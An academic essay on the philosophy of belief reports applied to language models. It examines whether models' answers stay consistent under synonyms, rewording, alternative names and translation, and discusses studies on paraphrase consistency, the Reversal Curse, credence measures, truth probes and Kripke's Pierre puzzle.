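Most theories of belief reports concentrate on how the report fits the believer, but Larson and Ludlow expect to learn more from how it fits the hearer. The hearer's role explains why people's tolerance for rewording varies so much, but it doesn't settle which reports are true. Without Segal's premise, a report of Galileo's beliefs might have to use his own words to be strictly true. Our English reports would then be false but useful, which is no easier to accept than the naive Russellian's claim that some reports are true but misleading.

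### What each analysis predicts

The table below starts from a true report, "The model believes that Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn*", and makes four separate changes to its that-clause: replacing "wrote" with the synonym "authored", rearranging the clause into the passive, replacing "Mark Twain" with the coreferring name "Samuel Clemens", and translating the clause into French along with the rest of the report. "Stays true" means that, under the analysis, the change can't make the report false, while "may become false" means only that the analysis allows it to.

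| Version | Analysis | Synonym | Rearrangement | Coreferring name | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Sets of possible worlds | stays true | stays true | stays true | stays true |
| Strict | Russellian contents | stays true | stays true, if contents assign roles | stays true | stays true |
| Strict | Russellian contents plus notions | normally stays true | normally stays true | may become false | normally stays true |
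| Strict | Fregean contents | stays true | stays true | may become false | stays true, if the senses match |
| Strict | Quoted sentence | may become false | may become false | may become false | may become false |
| Strict | ILF | may become false | may become false | may become false, unless the name moves out of the clause | may become false |
| Looser | Fregean contents, similar senses | stays true | stays true | depends on how similar the senses must be | stays true, if the senses are similar enough |
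| Looser | Sentence plus synonymy (Carnap, Church) | stays true | may become false | may become false, unless the names are synonyms | stays true, if the structure matches |
| Looser | ILF plus similarity | depends on the features | depends on the features | depends on the features, unless the name moves out of the clause | depends on the features |
| Looser | Samesaying | normally stays true | normally stays true | depends on what the reporter needs to convey | normally stays true |

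Theories of content disagree most about the name column. The puzzle about names also arises without a that-clause. In an example from *Intuition and the Substitution Argument*, Luthor wants to destroy Superman, but most people would deny that he wants to destroy Clark Kent.

Sentential accounts differ from most theories of content in how they treat rearranged sentences. For example, none of the steps Carnap permits turns an active sentence into a passive one. Kratzer (2022), in *Attitude Ascriptions and Speech Reports*, thinks semanticists should have listened to Carnap, because to deal with logically equivalent clauses they need his idea that the truth of a report can depend on the structure of its clause.

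Even the synonym column is open to dispute. Salmon's *Recurrence* (2011) discusses Hilary Putnam's 1954 proposal that sentences that pass Church's test are strictly synonymous only if they also have the same logical form. "Lawyers are lawyers" repeats a word, unlike "Lawyers are attorneys", so a follower of Putnam could say that the two sentences have different forms and express different beliefs. *Recurrence* criticizes in detail the theory that Kit Fine later developed from this idea.

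"May become false" states a possibility, not a forecast. A believer can stand in the belief relation to many trees or sentences at once. If a model gives the same answer in every wording and every language, that does not count against the strict ILF theory, because the model may believe all the trees.

### From an answer to a report

Paraphrase and translation tests change the words put to the model, whereas the table keeps the model fixed and changes the words of the person describing it. The tests don't require anyone to report a belief. Disquotation and its converse can connect the model's answers to belief reports, as they did for Ann. If we take the model's yes about Mark Twain as acceptance and its no about Samuel Clemens as denial, changing the name in a true report makes it false.

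This result contradicts every analysis with "stays true" in the name column. But anyone who holds one of those analyses can keep it by rejecting one of the principles, as naive Russellians reject converse disquotation. So the test counts only against holding such an analysis together with both principles.

The principles aren't neutral between the analyses, either. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's wording, someone who accepts a sentence believes what the sentence expresses, which is already close to saying that people believe contents. A sententialist would want a version in which someone who accepts a sentence believes the sentence itself.

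Translation tests also need the principle that translating a true sentence produces another true sentence, which Kripke used alongside disquotation. If a model accepts "Mark Twain a écrit *Huckleberry Finn*", disquotation in French supports only a report in French, and we need the translation principle to get a report in English. But whether translation preserves the truth of belief reports is the question in the last column of the table, so a test that relies on the principle can't also be evidence for it.

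Even if a chat model's replies count as sincere acceptance or denial, converse disquotation fails for some reports, because part of the that-clause can reflect the reporter's point of view. Lederman adapts a case from the linguist Janet Dean Fodor. Four people run in four different races. John believes that two of them lost but has no idea which two. In fact, all four won. "John believes two winners lost" is true on one reading, though John would never assent to "Two winners lost." Moving "two winners" out of the that-clause doesn't capture this reading, since there is no particular winner who John believes lost. If we asked a model in John's position whether two winners lost, its reply would be "no," but the report that it believes two winners lost could still be true.

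A sententialist could try to define "believe" in terms of answers. On what Lederman calls a simple-minded version of sententialism, "believe" means "would assent to a salient translation of", so asking a model questions is the obvious way to find out what it believes. But suppose the model says yes when asked in English whether Mark Twain wrote the book, and no when asked in French. Whether it believes that he wrote the book depends on which translation is salient, and the two answers don't determine that.

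### Why might the answer change?

Even if we accept the principles, a changed answer has at least five possible explanations:

- Sampling noise. The model picks its tokens partly at random, so it might have given a different answer to exactly the same question.
- A misunderstood question. The model may have taken "Samuel Clemens" to be some other man, or misread an unusual construction.
- No stable belief. The answer may depend on so many irrelevant details of the prompt that there is nothing to report.
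- Two beliefs. The model may believe that the man wrote the book and also, thinking of him in another way, that he did not.
- A fine-grained object of belief. The model may believe what one wording gives and not what the other gives, because these are different things to believe.

A tester can estimate noise by repeating identical prompts. Follow-up questions can reveal a misunderstanding. If adding a blank line or a greeting shifts the answers as much as changing the name does, the model probably has no stable belief.

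Naive Russellian and Fregean accounts of Ann's beliefs are much harder to tell apart. A naive Russellian says that she believes one content in one way and its negation in another. A Fregean says that she believes two fine-grained contents that don't contradict each other. Both expect her to give the same answers, ask for the same autographs and react with the same surprise when she learns the truth. The same goes for a model, so asking it more questions won't decide between the two accounts. We would have to rely on arguments about the reports themselves, such as Schiffer's objection to naive Russellianism.

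### An invented example

Suppose a tester asks a model a yes-or-no question in several wordings, 200 times each, always in a new conversation with the same settings. She asks the original wording in two separate batches to see how much the answers vary when nothing changes. The figures are invented.

| Question | Yes answers out of 200 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Did Mark Twain write *Huckleberry Finn*? | 180 | 90% |
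| The same words, second batch | 176 | 88% |
| Did Mark Twain author *Huckleberry Finn*? | 179 | 89.5% |
| Was *Huckleberry Finn* written by Mark Twain? | 174 | 87% |
| Did Samuel Clemens write *Huckleberry Finn*? | 120 | 60% |
| Est-ce que Mark Twain a écrit *Huckleberry Finn* ? | 150 | 75% |

Over both batches, the model answered yes to the original question in 356 of 400 runs (89%). If a new wording made no difference, its share of yes answers in 200 runs would usually be within about 5 percentage points of 89%. The synonym and the passive are well inside this range. The drops of 29 points for "Samuel Clemens" and 14 points for French are too large to plausibly be noise.

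Two runs of the original question produce one yes and one no with probability 2 × 0.89 × 0.11, or about 20%. The original and passive versions produce different answers about 21% of the time. A tester who asked each question only once could easily mistake this disagreement for sensitivity to grammar, when nearly all of it would have occurred without any rewording.

The Clemens question needs its own baseline for how often answers differ between runs. An answer to it differs from an answer to the original question about 42% of the time, but two answers to the Clemens question differ from each other 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). So although the model steadily answers yes about Twain, it does not steadily answer no about Clemens.

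Suppose the tester goes back to the 80 conversations in which the model answered no and asks who Samuel Clemens was. If most of the answers describe a dentist in Ohio, the model was using the name for a different man, and we can't use its no to decide whether "Clemens" can replace "Twain" in a report. If most describe a steamboat pilot from Missouri who never wrote a book, the model has the right man but, like Ann, has failed to connect his two names, at least within those conversations.

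How to describe the model as a whole depends on what counts as the believer. If the believer is the set of weights, there is one believer, and it gives mixed answers about Clemens. A report that it does or doesn't believe he wrote the book omits the most important fact, which is that the answers are mixed. If the believer is the thread, as Chalmers argues, there are 200 believers. Of these, 120 say that Clemens wrote the book and 80 say that he didn't, so the report shouldn't begin with "the model believes".

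The 14-point drop in French is harder to interpret. The model may be worse at understanding French questions, or it may have learned less about the novel from French text. Neither explanation requires a belief whose object is an English sentence.

Given these figures, a reporter who wants to help a hearer predict the model's answers can use either "wrote" or "authored", but should mention that the model is much less reliable when a question calls the author Samuel Clemens.

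## Do a model's answers stay the same when the question is reworded?

A model's answers usually stay the same when the question is reworded, but exceptions are common. In several studies from 2025 and 2026, researchers changed only the wording of their questions, and models gave conflicting answers to a sizeable minority of them. The share depends on what the researchers changed and how they counted conflicts.

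### How to count agreement

Suppose a tester asks who wrote *Huckleberry Finn* in n different wordings, and the model gives the answer a in c(a) of them. We can measure agreement as the share of pairs of wordings that get the same answer:

> agreement = [sum over all answers a of c(a) × (c(a) − 1)] / [n × (n − 1)]

If a model is asked the same question in five wordings and answers "Mark Twain" four times and "Nathaniel Hawthorne" once, six of the ten pairs of wordings get matching answers, so its consistency score is 0.6. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar et al., 2021) used a similar pairwise score to test the fill-in-the-blank models of the time on 328 phrasings of 38 relations, and every model did poorly.

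To use the formula, we have to decide whether differently worded answers can count as the same, and the score depends on that decision. If the model answers "Mark Twain" three times and "Samuel Clemens" twice, its score is 0.4 if we compare the words and 1 if we compare the people named.

Many researchers avoid this problem by comparing only whether the answers are correct. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) defines several such measures. Suppose a model is asked three questions, each in its original wording and four rewordings. It gets the first question right in all five wordings, the second in four and the third in one. It gets the original wording right for only the first two questions. Its accuracy is two thirds both on the original wordings and over all fifteen. But it gets only one question right in every wording, though it gets each question right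 in at least one.

*RoParQ* (2025) instead measures how much a model's accuracy varies across paraphrases. It takes the standard deviation of accuracy over three paraphrases of each question, averages these figures across questions, and reports the negative base-2 logarithm of the average. An average of 1/8 scores 3, and an average of 1/16 scores 4. If a model answers all three paraphrases of a question incorrectly, the standard deviation for that question is zero, even if the model gives a different wrong answer each time.

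### Paraphrases that change several things at once

Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models on factual questions and mathematics problems. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, and the researchers discarded any that shared too many words with the original or failed either of two automatic checks for sameness of meaning. People reviewed about 1,250 of the remaining pairs and judged that both questions meant exactly the same thing in 92% to 98% of them, depending on the dataset.

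Average accuracy typically fell by no more than 5 percentage points, but up to 47% of questions received conflicting results across their wordings. For up to 23%, the result for the original wording differed from the most common result. The newest models tested, GPT-4.1 and the Qwen 3 family, date from 2025, and later models may well be more consistent. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found a similar pattern. On average, its models gave the same answer to every wording of 70% to 85% of questions and two to four different answers to the rest.

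Faghih and colleagues used deterministic decoding, in which the model always picks its most probable token. This rules out sampling noise, but it can make a small change in probability look large. If one wording gives "Mark" a probability of 0.51 and "Nathaniel" 0.49, and another wording reverses these figures, the answer flips although each probability changed by only 0.02.

Faulty paraphrases could explain some of the conflicts. If 4% of paraphrases change the meaning, a set of five contains at least one that does about 18% of the time. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 94.0% on the original wordings to an average of 89.7% across wordings, but it was 93.6% when the researchers took the model's most common answer to each problem. Either a few faulty paraphrases or occasional calculation errors would have this effect. Faulty paraphrases are a less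 likely explanation when most wordings disagree with the original, and a stricter check of the paraphrases left the study's conclusions unchanged.

Some of the conflicts are also between a wrong answer and no answer. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-3.5's result for the original wording differed from its most common result on 21.8% of questions. Its original result was right on 9.1% of questions and its most common result on 6.8%, so at most 15.9% of questions can involve a change to or from a right answer. On at least 5.9%, the model must have given a wrong answer in one case and no answer in the other. Declining to answer is not denial, so these cases are weak evidence of what the model disbelieves.

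Faghih and colleagues conclude that models often have the relevant knowledge but retrieve it inconsistently, since a model that fails on one wording often succeeds on another. When a model reworded questions for itself, it recovered some of the missing answers. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) interprets such failures the same way but concedes that it is hard to determine directly whether a model knows a fact. This interpretation assumes that the two wordings test the same knowledge. A strict sententialist could say that the model believes one sentence and not the other, and the answers alone would not refute that view.

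Her explanation is least attractive for mathematics problems. A model has to work out each answer, so an awkward wording can cause a mistake in the calculation even if the model had no belief about the answer beforehand.

Models might also answer more consistently about sentences they saw in training. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) tested this with older open models and found that they were no more consistent across paraphrases of training text than of unseen text. That counts against explaining the results by memory for exact wording. But for some of those models, the options' probabilities changed little between paraphrases while their ranking changed a lot. This can happen when a model gives the options nearly equal probabilities, in which case it may have no belief for a paraphrase to change.

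### Synonyms and rearranged sentences

On strict sentential accounts, unlike most theories of content, replacing a word with a synonym or making a sentence passive can make a true belief report false. General paraphrase studies can't show which of these changes affects a model's answers more, because one paraphrase often makes both and may also change a name. The paraphrasing instructions in *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) require the names of people and things to stay the same, but they still let vocabulary and grammar change together.

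There is a little more evidence about grammar. Faghih and colleagues cite a study by Meier and colleagues, which found that models have particular trouble with paraphrases that change the syntax more deeply. The best-known result comes from *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund and colleagues, 2023). They trained models on invented statements such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*" and then asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*. The models failed to answer correctly, and they gave the correct name no more probability than a random one.

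The researchers also asked GPT-4 about celebrities and their parents. It named the parent 79% of the time when given the celebrity, but named the celebrity only 33% of the time when given the parent.

The training evidently taught the models to get from the composer to the work, but not from the work to the composer. Misunderstanding is a poor explanation for this failure, because models could reverse a statement when it was in the prompt. Sampling noise is also a poor explanation, because the correct name was no more probable than other names.

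The reversal experiments test recall, so they don't show that the models believed "A is B" and not "B is A". A person may fail to recall whose mother Mary Lee Pfeiffer is, yet say yes at once when asked whether she is Tom Cruise's mother. "Was *Huckleberry Finn* written by Mark Twain?" also supplies both names, so it tests recognition. A belief report doesn't specify whether the believer can recall the answer or only recognize it.

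Later work suggests that the asymmetry comes from how models learn. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva and colleagues (2024) also trained models on text with its order reversed but names left intact, which greatly improved performance on reversed questions. In *On the Generalization of Language Models from In-Context Learning and Finetuning*, Lampinen and colleagues (2025) found that models often generalised more flexibly from statements in the prompt than from the same statements in training. But training could also produce reversals when the facts belonged to a larger body of connected knowledge, which an invented composer with a single known work lacks.

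### Different names for the same thing

In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) took 14,672 facts from the database Wikidata. They found other names for the subjects of these facts in Wikipedia's redirects, which send a reader who looks up "NYT" to the article on *The New York Times*. They then asked 13 models for each fact under each name, changing only the name in the question.

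Spelling variants, such as "J M Coetzee" without full stops, made the least difference to the answers. Aliases and abbreviations made a much larger difference, and initials like "NYT" were especially difficult. Common errors in names fell in between. Larger models in a family tended to be more consistent, but for some facts even the stronger models, including GPT-4o-mini, gave a right answer under one name and a wrong one under another. In a preliminary test on a different set of questions, the older model Pythia-12B did this for 23.7% of pairs of names.

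Pythia-12B correctly identified David Guetta as a DJ, but answered that he was an actor when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. When asked which sport José García Castro plays, it incorrectly answered baseball, but it correctly answered soccer when the question used his other name, Pepillo II. So the name an encyclopedia prefers doesn't always get the right answer from a model.

Nishida and colleagues repeated the test with a second wording of each question. Accuracy could change, but the differences between kinds of name largely remained, so an unlucky choice of wording doesn't explain them. They also discarded aliases that matched the main name of something else in Wikidata, which removes the most obvious cases where the model could confuse one thing with another.

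But a model may still fail to recognise "Jack Back", or mistake him for someone else. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) treats whether models know that two names refer to one thing as a separate question. A tester would have to ask Pythia-12B who Jack Back is to find out whether it resembled Ann.

If a model learned facts separately for each name of a person or thing, its accuracy with a name should depend only on how often that name occurs in its training text. Nishida and colleagues found that the total frequency of all the names often helped to predict accuracy as well. They conclude that a model's memory for facts depends partly, but not entirely, on which name is used.

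This finding makes it less plausible that a model has a separate set of sentences for each name. It is roughly what we would expect on Crimmins and Perry's account if a model had several imperfectly connected notions of one man. But a naive Russellian can also accept the finding, and say that the model believes the same content whichever name is used, though some names make that content easier to access.

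### Minimal assent

Besides being right or wrong, a model's answer can be more or less probable. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) uses this to define a model's credence. In the paper's terms, a model *minimally assents* to p if it gives a high enough probability to "yes" as the next token after "Is it the case that p?"

A model can also assent by saying "sure" or "indeed", and it can refuse to answer. So they add up the probabilities of all the ways of assenting, as(p), and of all the ways of dissenting, ds(p), and ignore everything else:

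> credence in p = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

Suppose that after "Is it the case that Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn*?" a model gives assenting replies a total probability of 0.54, dissenting replies 0.06 and evasions 0.40. Its credence is the probability of assent divided by the probability of assent or dissent, which is 0.54/0.60, or 0.9. If the same question about Samuel Clemens gets 0.30 for assent and 0.20 for dissent, the credence is 0.6. Because the method uses probabilities directly, sampling noise doesn't affect it. Hofweber and colleagues point out that the method measures only revealed belief, so it would not work for a model that could lie.

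The formula assigns a credence to a proposition, but a tester can only put a sentence into the prompt. If "Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn*" gets 0.9 and the passive version gets 0.85, and both express the same proposition, the formula gives that proposition two credences. We could treat one wording as official, but the choice would be arbitrary. We could average over wordings, but we would first have to decide which ones express the same proposition. Or we could say that models have credences in sentences, which is a form of the metalinguistic account.

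Hofweber and colleagues face a similar-looking problem with negation. A model should be as likely to assent to "not p" as to dissent from p, but their definition of credence doesn't guarantee this. They reply that this is a requirement of rationality, not part of what credence is. That is a good answer for negation, because p and "not p" are different propositions and an irrational believer can have mismatched credences in them. It doesn't help with paraphrase, because two wordings of p express the same proposition, and even an irrational believer's credence function can't assign two numbers to one proposition.

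A Fregean can allow different credences when "Clemens" replaces "Twain" in a sentence, because she holds that the two sentences express different propositions. But she needs another solution when credences differ between the active and passive forms of a sentence.

### Negation

Unlike the other rewordings, negation changes a sentence's meaning. On every analysis, "Mark Twain did not write *Huckleberry Finn*" expresses a different belief from the sentence without "not". Testing a model with negated sentences therefore can't show whether a belief report relates the model to a content or a sentence, though it can show whether the model has a coherent belief to report.

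Hofweber and colleagues use an argument by the philosopher James Joyce to explain what is wrong with incoherent credences. Suppose a model has credence 0.7 in p and 0.6 in "not p". We can score these credences by adding the squares of their distances from the truth, counting a true proposition as 1 and a false one as 0. A lower total is better.

| Credences in p and "not p" | Score if p is true | Score if p is false |
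|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.405 | 0.605 |

The second pair adds up to 1 and is more accurate whether or not p is true, so anything that aims at the truth has a reason to avoid the first pair. Hofweber and colleagues think this reason applies to models fine-tuned for truthfulness, but not to models that have only learned to predict text. Much of that text is contradictory, so a model that reproduced it faithfully would give contradictory answers too.

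Other researchers have looked for beliefs inside models with probes, small classifiers that take a model's activations as input. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) examined two kinds of probe using Meta's LLaMA 30b. They trained probes of the first kind, developed by Azaria and Mitchell, to separate true statements from false ones on topics such as cities and animals, then tested them on scientific facts and negated versions of those facts. About half of the negated sentences were true, so guessing would score about 50%.

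| Layer of the model | Plain facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, after more training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |
| Fourth from last | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| Eighth from last | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |

The extra training covered the plain versions of the scientific facts, along with negated sentences about companies. It only slightly improved the probes' accuracy on negated facts.

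The second kind, from Burns and colleagues, learns without labels. The probe receives a sentence and its negation, and it outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each. Training pushes the two numbers, a and b, to add up to 1 and to be far apart, by minimising this quantity:

> (1 − a − b)² + (the smaller of a and b)²

A probe can do very well at this without detecting truth. If it outputs 0.97 for every plain sentence and 0.03 for every negated one, the total is only 0.0009. Levinstein and Herrmann found nearly this pattern in a probe that had learned to detect the word "not". At the last layer, its average output was 0.968 for plain sentences and 0.035 for negated ones, and its accuracy was 55.2%.

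LLaMA 30b may have represented truth well while the probes detected something else that correlated with it, so these results don't show that the model had incoherent beliefs. For example, a probe that detected whether a sentence is "true and commonly believed" would pass most tests that use uncontroversial facts.

### Conditions for an internal belief

In a later paper, the same two philosophers asked what a good probe should be looking for. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions, each of which an internal representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

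- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right about matters on which we expect the model to have true beliefs.
- **Coherence:** it is roughly consistent, handles combinations of sentences, and stays the same when a sentence is reworded without a change of meaning.
- **Uniformity:** it works in the same way for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- **Use:** the model relies on it to determine what to output.

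To check whether a model uses a representation, researchers can alter it and see whether the model's performance gets worse. Herrmann and Levinstein report some weak evidence that current models don't represent truth uniformly across different kinds of statements. Marks and Tegmark found that the pattern of activations marking true statements about cities seems to differ between plain and negated sentences.

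The rewording condition favours the view that the object of belief is a state of affairs rather than a sentence. In the paper's example, believing that the cup is to the right of the dog should count as believing that the dog is to the left of the cup, because both sentences express the same state of affairs. But "Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn*" and "Samuel Clemens wrote *Huckleberry Finn*" arguably express the same state of affairs too. If the condition covers them, Ann, who accepts only one of them, fails it even though she is perfectly rational. The condition would be better if it covered only rewordings that the believer can recognise as equivalent.

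Herrmann and Levinstein note that most attempts to find beliefs in models have tested natural-language sentences. They suggest looking for something more directly propositional in how a model represents possibilities. If researchers found it, they could group together wordings that the model itself treats alike.

### How stable are the beliefs?

A changed answer may also mean that the model never had a stable belief. Two recent studies measure stability by keeping the wording of a claim the same and changing what accompanies it.

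In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) asked 21 models whether statements such as "The city of Surat is located in India" were true, false or neither. They then asked again after adding 100 other statements to the prompt. Some came from well-known fiction, such as one placing Bikini Bottom in the Pacific Ocean, and others were about invented places that would not have appeared in any model's training data.

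The researchers measured what share of the true statements a model had accepted were ones it then stopped accepting. For cities, the median rate was over 50% when the prompt included invented places, but 27% when it included fictional places.

Rewording can't be the cause, because the statement about Surat never changes. But a model that stops calling the statement true may have answered "neither" rather than "false". After a hundred sentences about places that don't exist, it may also have treated the question as being about an imaginary world.

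With probes, the corresponding rates were below 8% in every domain. The researchers retrained the probe with the extra statements labelled as true, but didn't show the model those statements when they recorded its activations. The low rates therefore show that the probe's dividing line hardly moved, but not that the models kept their beliefs internally while a misleading prompt changed their answers.

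Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, adapt a theory of belief by the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb. On that theory, a stable belief remains probable enough given anything else that the believer doesn't reject. Their score is the share of these other claims that leave the belief standing:

> stability of P = (number of claims x for which the probability of P given x stays above the threshold) / (number of claims x)

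Here x is any other claim in the test that the model believes or is undecided about. The researchers estimated the probabilities by running a probe on the model's activations for sentences of the form "Given x, P." The threshold is the lowest probability that the probe gives to any claim it classes as believed. If x can be any of 50 claims and P's probability stays above the threshold for 44 of them, P's stability is 0.88.

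They tested 12 models with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters. The typical score was 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for definitions of words and 0.71 for the uses of medicines. The strength of a model's belief explained less than half of the variation in stability.

To test whether the score was related to behaviour, they paired claims that a model believed about equally strongly and challenged its answers three times in conversation. In 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, the model's support for its answer changed more, on average, for the belief with the lower score. But the differences were small, and only 11 of the 36 were clearly above zero.

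Strength and stability are distinct, so a tester can't dismiss a changed answer as a weakly held belief just because the model's credence was moderate. The stability score uses only one wording of each claim, so it doesn't separate the other explanations. Researchers could combine it with a test that uses different names for the same person, which could help. If a model's answers changed with the name mostly for beliefs with low stability, that would suggest the beliefs were fragile. If they also changed for very stable beliefs, and the model could say who each name referred to, the way it thinks of the person would be a better explanation.

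## Do a model's answers stay the same when the question is translated?

Pierre grows up in France and speaks only French. He hears about a beautiful city called "Londres", and he says sincerely, "Londres est jolie" ("London is pretty"). Later he moves to an ugly part of London and picks up English from his neighbours, without translating anything into French. He learns to call his new home "London" and accepts the English sentence "London is not pretty". He never suspects that this is the city he admired from France, so he doesn't change his mind about Londres.

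Kripke invented Pierre in *A Puzzle About Belief* to derive a contradiction without exchanging one name for another in a belief report. He needed only disquotation, its converse, and the principle that a translation of a true sentence is also true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the steps:

1. Pierre accepts "Londres est jolie."
2. By disquotation in French, "Pierre croit que Londres est jolie" is true.
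3. By the translation principle, "Pierre believes that London is pretty" is true.
4. Pierre accepts "London is not pretty."
5. By disquotation in English, Pierre believes that London is not pretty.
6. Pierre rejects "London is pretty."
7. By converse disquotation, Pierre does not believe that London is pretty.

According to steps 3 and 5, Pierre has contradictory beliefs, although he has made no mistake in reasoning. Steps 3 and 7 contradict each other, so anyone who accepts both contradicts himself.

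Ann's beliefs about Twain seemed to show that coreferring names can't be swapped after "believes". Kripke compares that argument to a supposed proof against a hypothesis in topology that uses a contradictory principle of set theory. Such a proof is no evidence for or against the hypothesis. If disquotation and translation produce the same trouble without swapping names, Ann's case doesn't show that swapping names is the mistake.

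Strict sentential accounts, including the strict ILF theory, can block the argument at step 3. On these accounts, the French and English reports relate Pierre to different objects, so one can be true and the other false. An objection in the encyclopedia is that a faithful translation of a belief report seems to preserve its truth. If Larson and Ludlow leave that judgement to a theory of usage, they have to explain why they build the equally strong judgement about names into the meaning of the report.

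A Fregean can also reject step 3 by arguing that Pierre's "Londres" has a different sense from our "London", so we have mistranslated him. Kripke replies that names of famous cities belong to a common language, not to each speaker's private version of it. Naive Russellians accept steps 3 and 5 but reject step 7 because they reject converse disquotation.

It may be a mistake to take the report's words so directly from Pierre's. *Translating Utterances, Reporting Beliefs* accepts "London is pretty" as a translation of what he said but denies that we must use those words to report what he believes. People express their beliefs only roughly, and Pierre may believe only that the parts of London he has seen in pictures are pretty. *Kripke's Principle of Disquotation and the Epistemology of Belief Ascription* goes further and argues that we have no principled justification for ascribing either belief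 to him.

*Computational Thought Experiments for a More Rigorous Philosophy and Science* (2024) describes Pierre's case in terms of belief tokens, the particular states in his head, instead of types of belief. He has one token connected with "Londres" and another with "London", and there is nothing mysterious about that. But the report "Pierre believes that London is pretty" doesn't mention a token, so we still need to know when a token makes it true.

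### Is a multilingual model in Pierre's position?

If a model accepts "Londres est jolie" and rejects "London is pretty", and we treat its answers as sincere, we can derive the same contradiction about the model. But Pierre has an excuse, since he lacks information, not logical acumen, as Lewis (1981) says in *What Puzzling Pierre Does Not Believe*. Most chat models will translate "Londres" as "London" on request, which Pierre can't do. A model that makes this translation and still gives conflicting answers has the information Pierre lacks but hasn't used it.

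However, models don't always connect the names. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) examined whether models represent the people and things in a fact the same way across languages. This alignment correlated strongly with giving the same answer in different languages, and without it models hardly ever recalled facts consistently. Two kinds of prompt that improved alignment also improved consistency.

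Some conflicting answers may therefore have a cause like Pierre's. But a model can also fail to match a name with its translation because it doesn't recognise the name at all, whereas Pierre has heard plenty about the city under both names. Follow-up questions about each name could distinguish these cases.

### Agreement and accuracy

A model that knows less in Chinese than in English will give different answers in the two languages even if it has no conflicting beliefs. Researchers therefore need to know how much of the disagreement comes from differences in accuracy.

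In *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. One of their two sets of questions covers general facts in 13 languages. When a model answered directly in the language of the question, accuracy was 66.5% in English, 64.4% in French, 50.2% in Russian, 43.3% in Arabic and 37.3% in Chinese. If the English and Chinese figures covered the same questions, at least 29% of those questions would have received a right answer in English and a wrong one in Chinese.

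Across all pairs of languages, answers agreed 49.8% of the time. Other ways of prompting increased both accuracy and agreement, so Diskind and colleagues calculated how much agreement the better accuracy would produce by itself. They sorted pairs of answers into three groups: both right, one right and both wrong. Then they used this formula:

> expected agreement = sum over the three groups of (old rate of agreement in the group × new share of pairs in the group)

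Suppose that two right answers always agree, a right answer never agrees with a wrong one, and two wrong answers agree 20% of the time. If, under a new prompt, both answers are right in 60% of pairs and both are wrong in 20%, expected agreement is 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 64%. Any agreement above 64% comes from something other than accuracy.

The actual results, with direct answers as the baseline, were:

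| How the model reached its answer | Observed agreement | Expected from accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 49.8% | (baseline) |
| Reasoning in the language of the question | 58.5% | 56.8% |
| Reasoning in a language it chose | 70.8% | 66.4% |
| Combining attempts in many languages | 74.1% | 68.1% |

In the last row, agreement rose by 24.3 percentage points, and better accuracy accounts for 18.3 of them. So most of the disagreement this method removed came from wrong answers that the model could correct, not from a settled opinion in each language. Another language model judged whether answers matched. Diskind and colleagues found no errors when they checked 100 examples by hand, but they warn that such a judge can make mistakes with aliases.

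Trying several languages also helped more than trying one language repeatedly. With 13 attempts in the language of the question, at least one was right for 76.1% of questions, compared with 86.3% with attempts spread across the languages. Both figures count lucky guesses, so they overestimate what the model knows, but luck alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

In one example, a model had to say in Italian where the Argentine lawyer Rubén Saúl Stiglitz got his law degree. It named the University of Buenos Aires when it worked through English and, correctly, the National University of La Plata when it worked through Spanish. If a belief report describes what the model is disposed to say, it has to specify how someone asks, so we can't simply report that the model believes he studied at La Plata.

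Models were much more stable within a single answer. Diskind and colleagues also had models work through a question in several languages one after another, and in 99% of cases the answer stayed the same after the first change of language. The models may just have been copying their earlier answers, but the result still suggests that conflicts between languages arise mostly between conversations. Pierre, by contrast, holds his conflicting opinions at the same time. If the believer is the thread, as Chalmers proposes, many of the conflicts between a model's answers are between different believers.

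*Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) measures agreement differently. It takes the claims that a model judges correctly in English and calculates the share it also judges correctly in another language. A model therefore gets no credit for making the same mistake in both languages, which makes sense for a fact-checker, but shared mistakes matter for belief reports. A model that says Nathaniel Hawthorne wrote *Huckleberry Finn* in both English and French is a better candidate for having one false belief than a model that names a different wrong author in each.

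*Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) compares how often each answer occurs. The researchers asked Gemma 3 12B, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen 3 30B-A3B and Llama 4 Maverick each question many times, converted the answers into English, and measured the difference between languages with the Jensen-Shannon distance. If P and Q are the proportions of each answer in two languages, and M is the average of P and Q, the distance is:

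> √[½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)]

Here KL(P, M) is the sum, over all answers, of P × log₂(P/M). The distance is 0 if the answer proportions are the same in both languages and 1 if the model never gives the same answer in both. If a model answers "Twain" 90% of the time and "Hawthorne" 10% of the time in English, but 60% and 40% in French, the distance is about 0.30. The study found that the models' factual answers were "systematically unstable" across languages.

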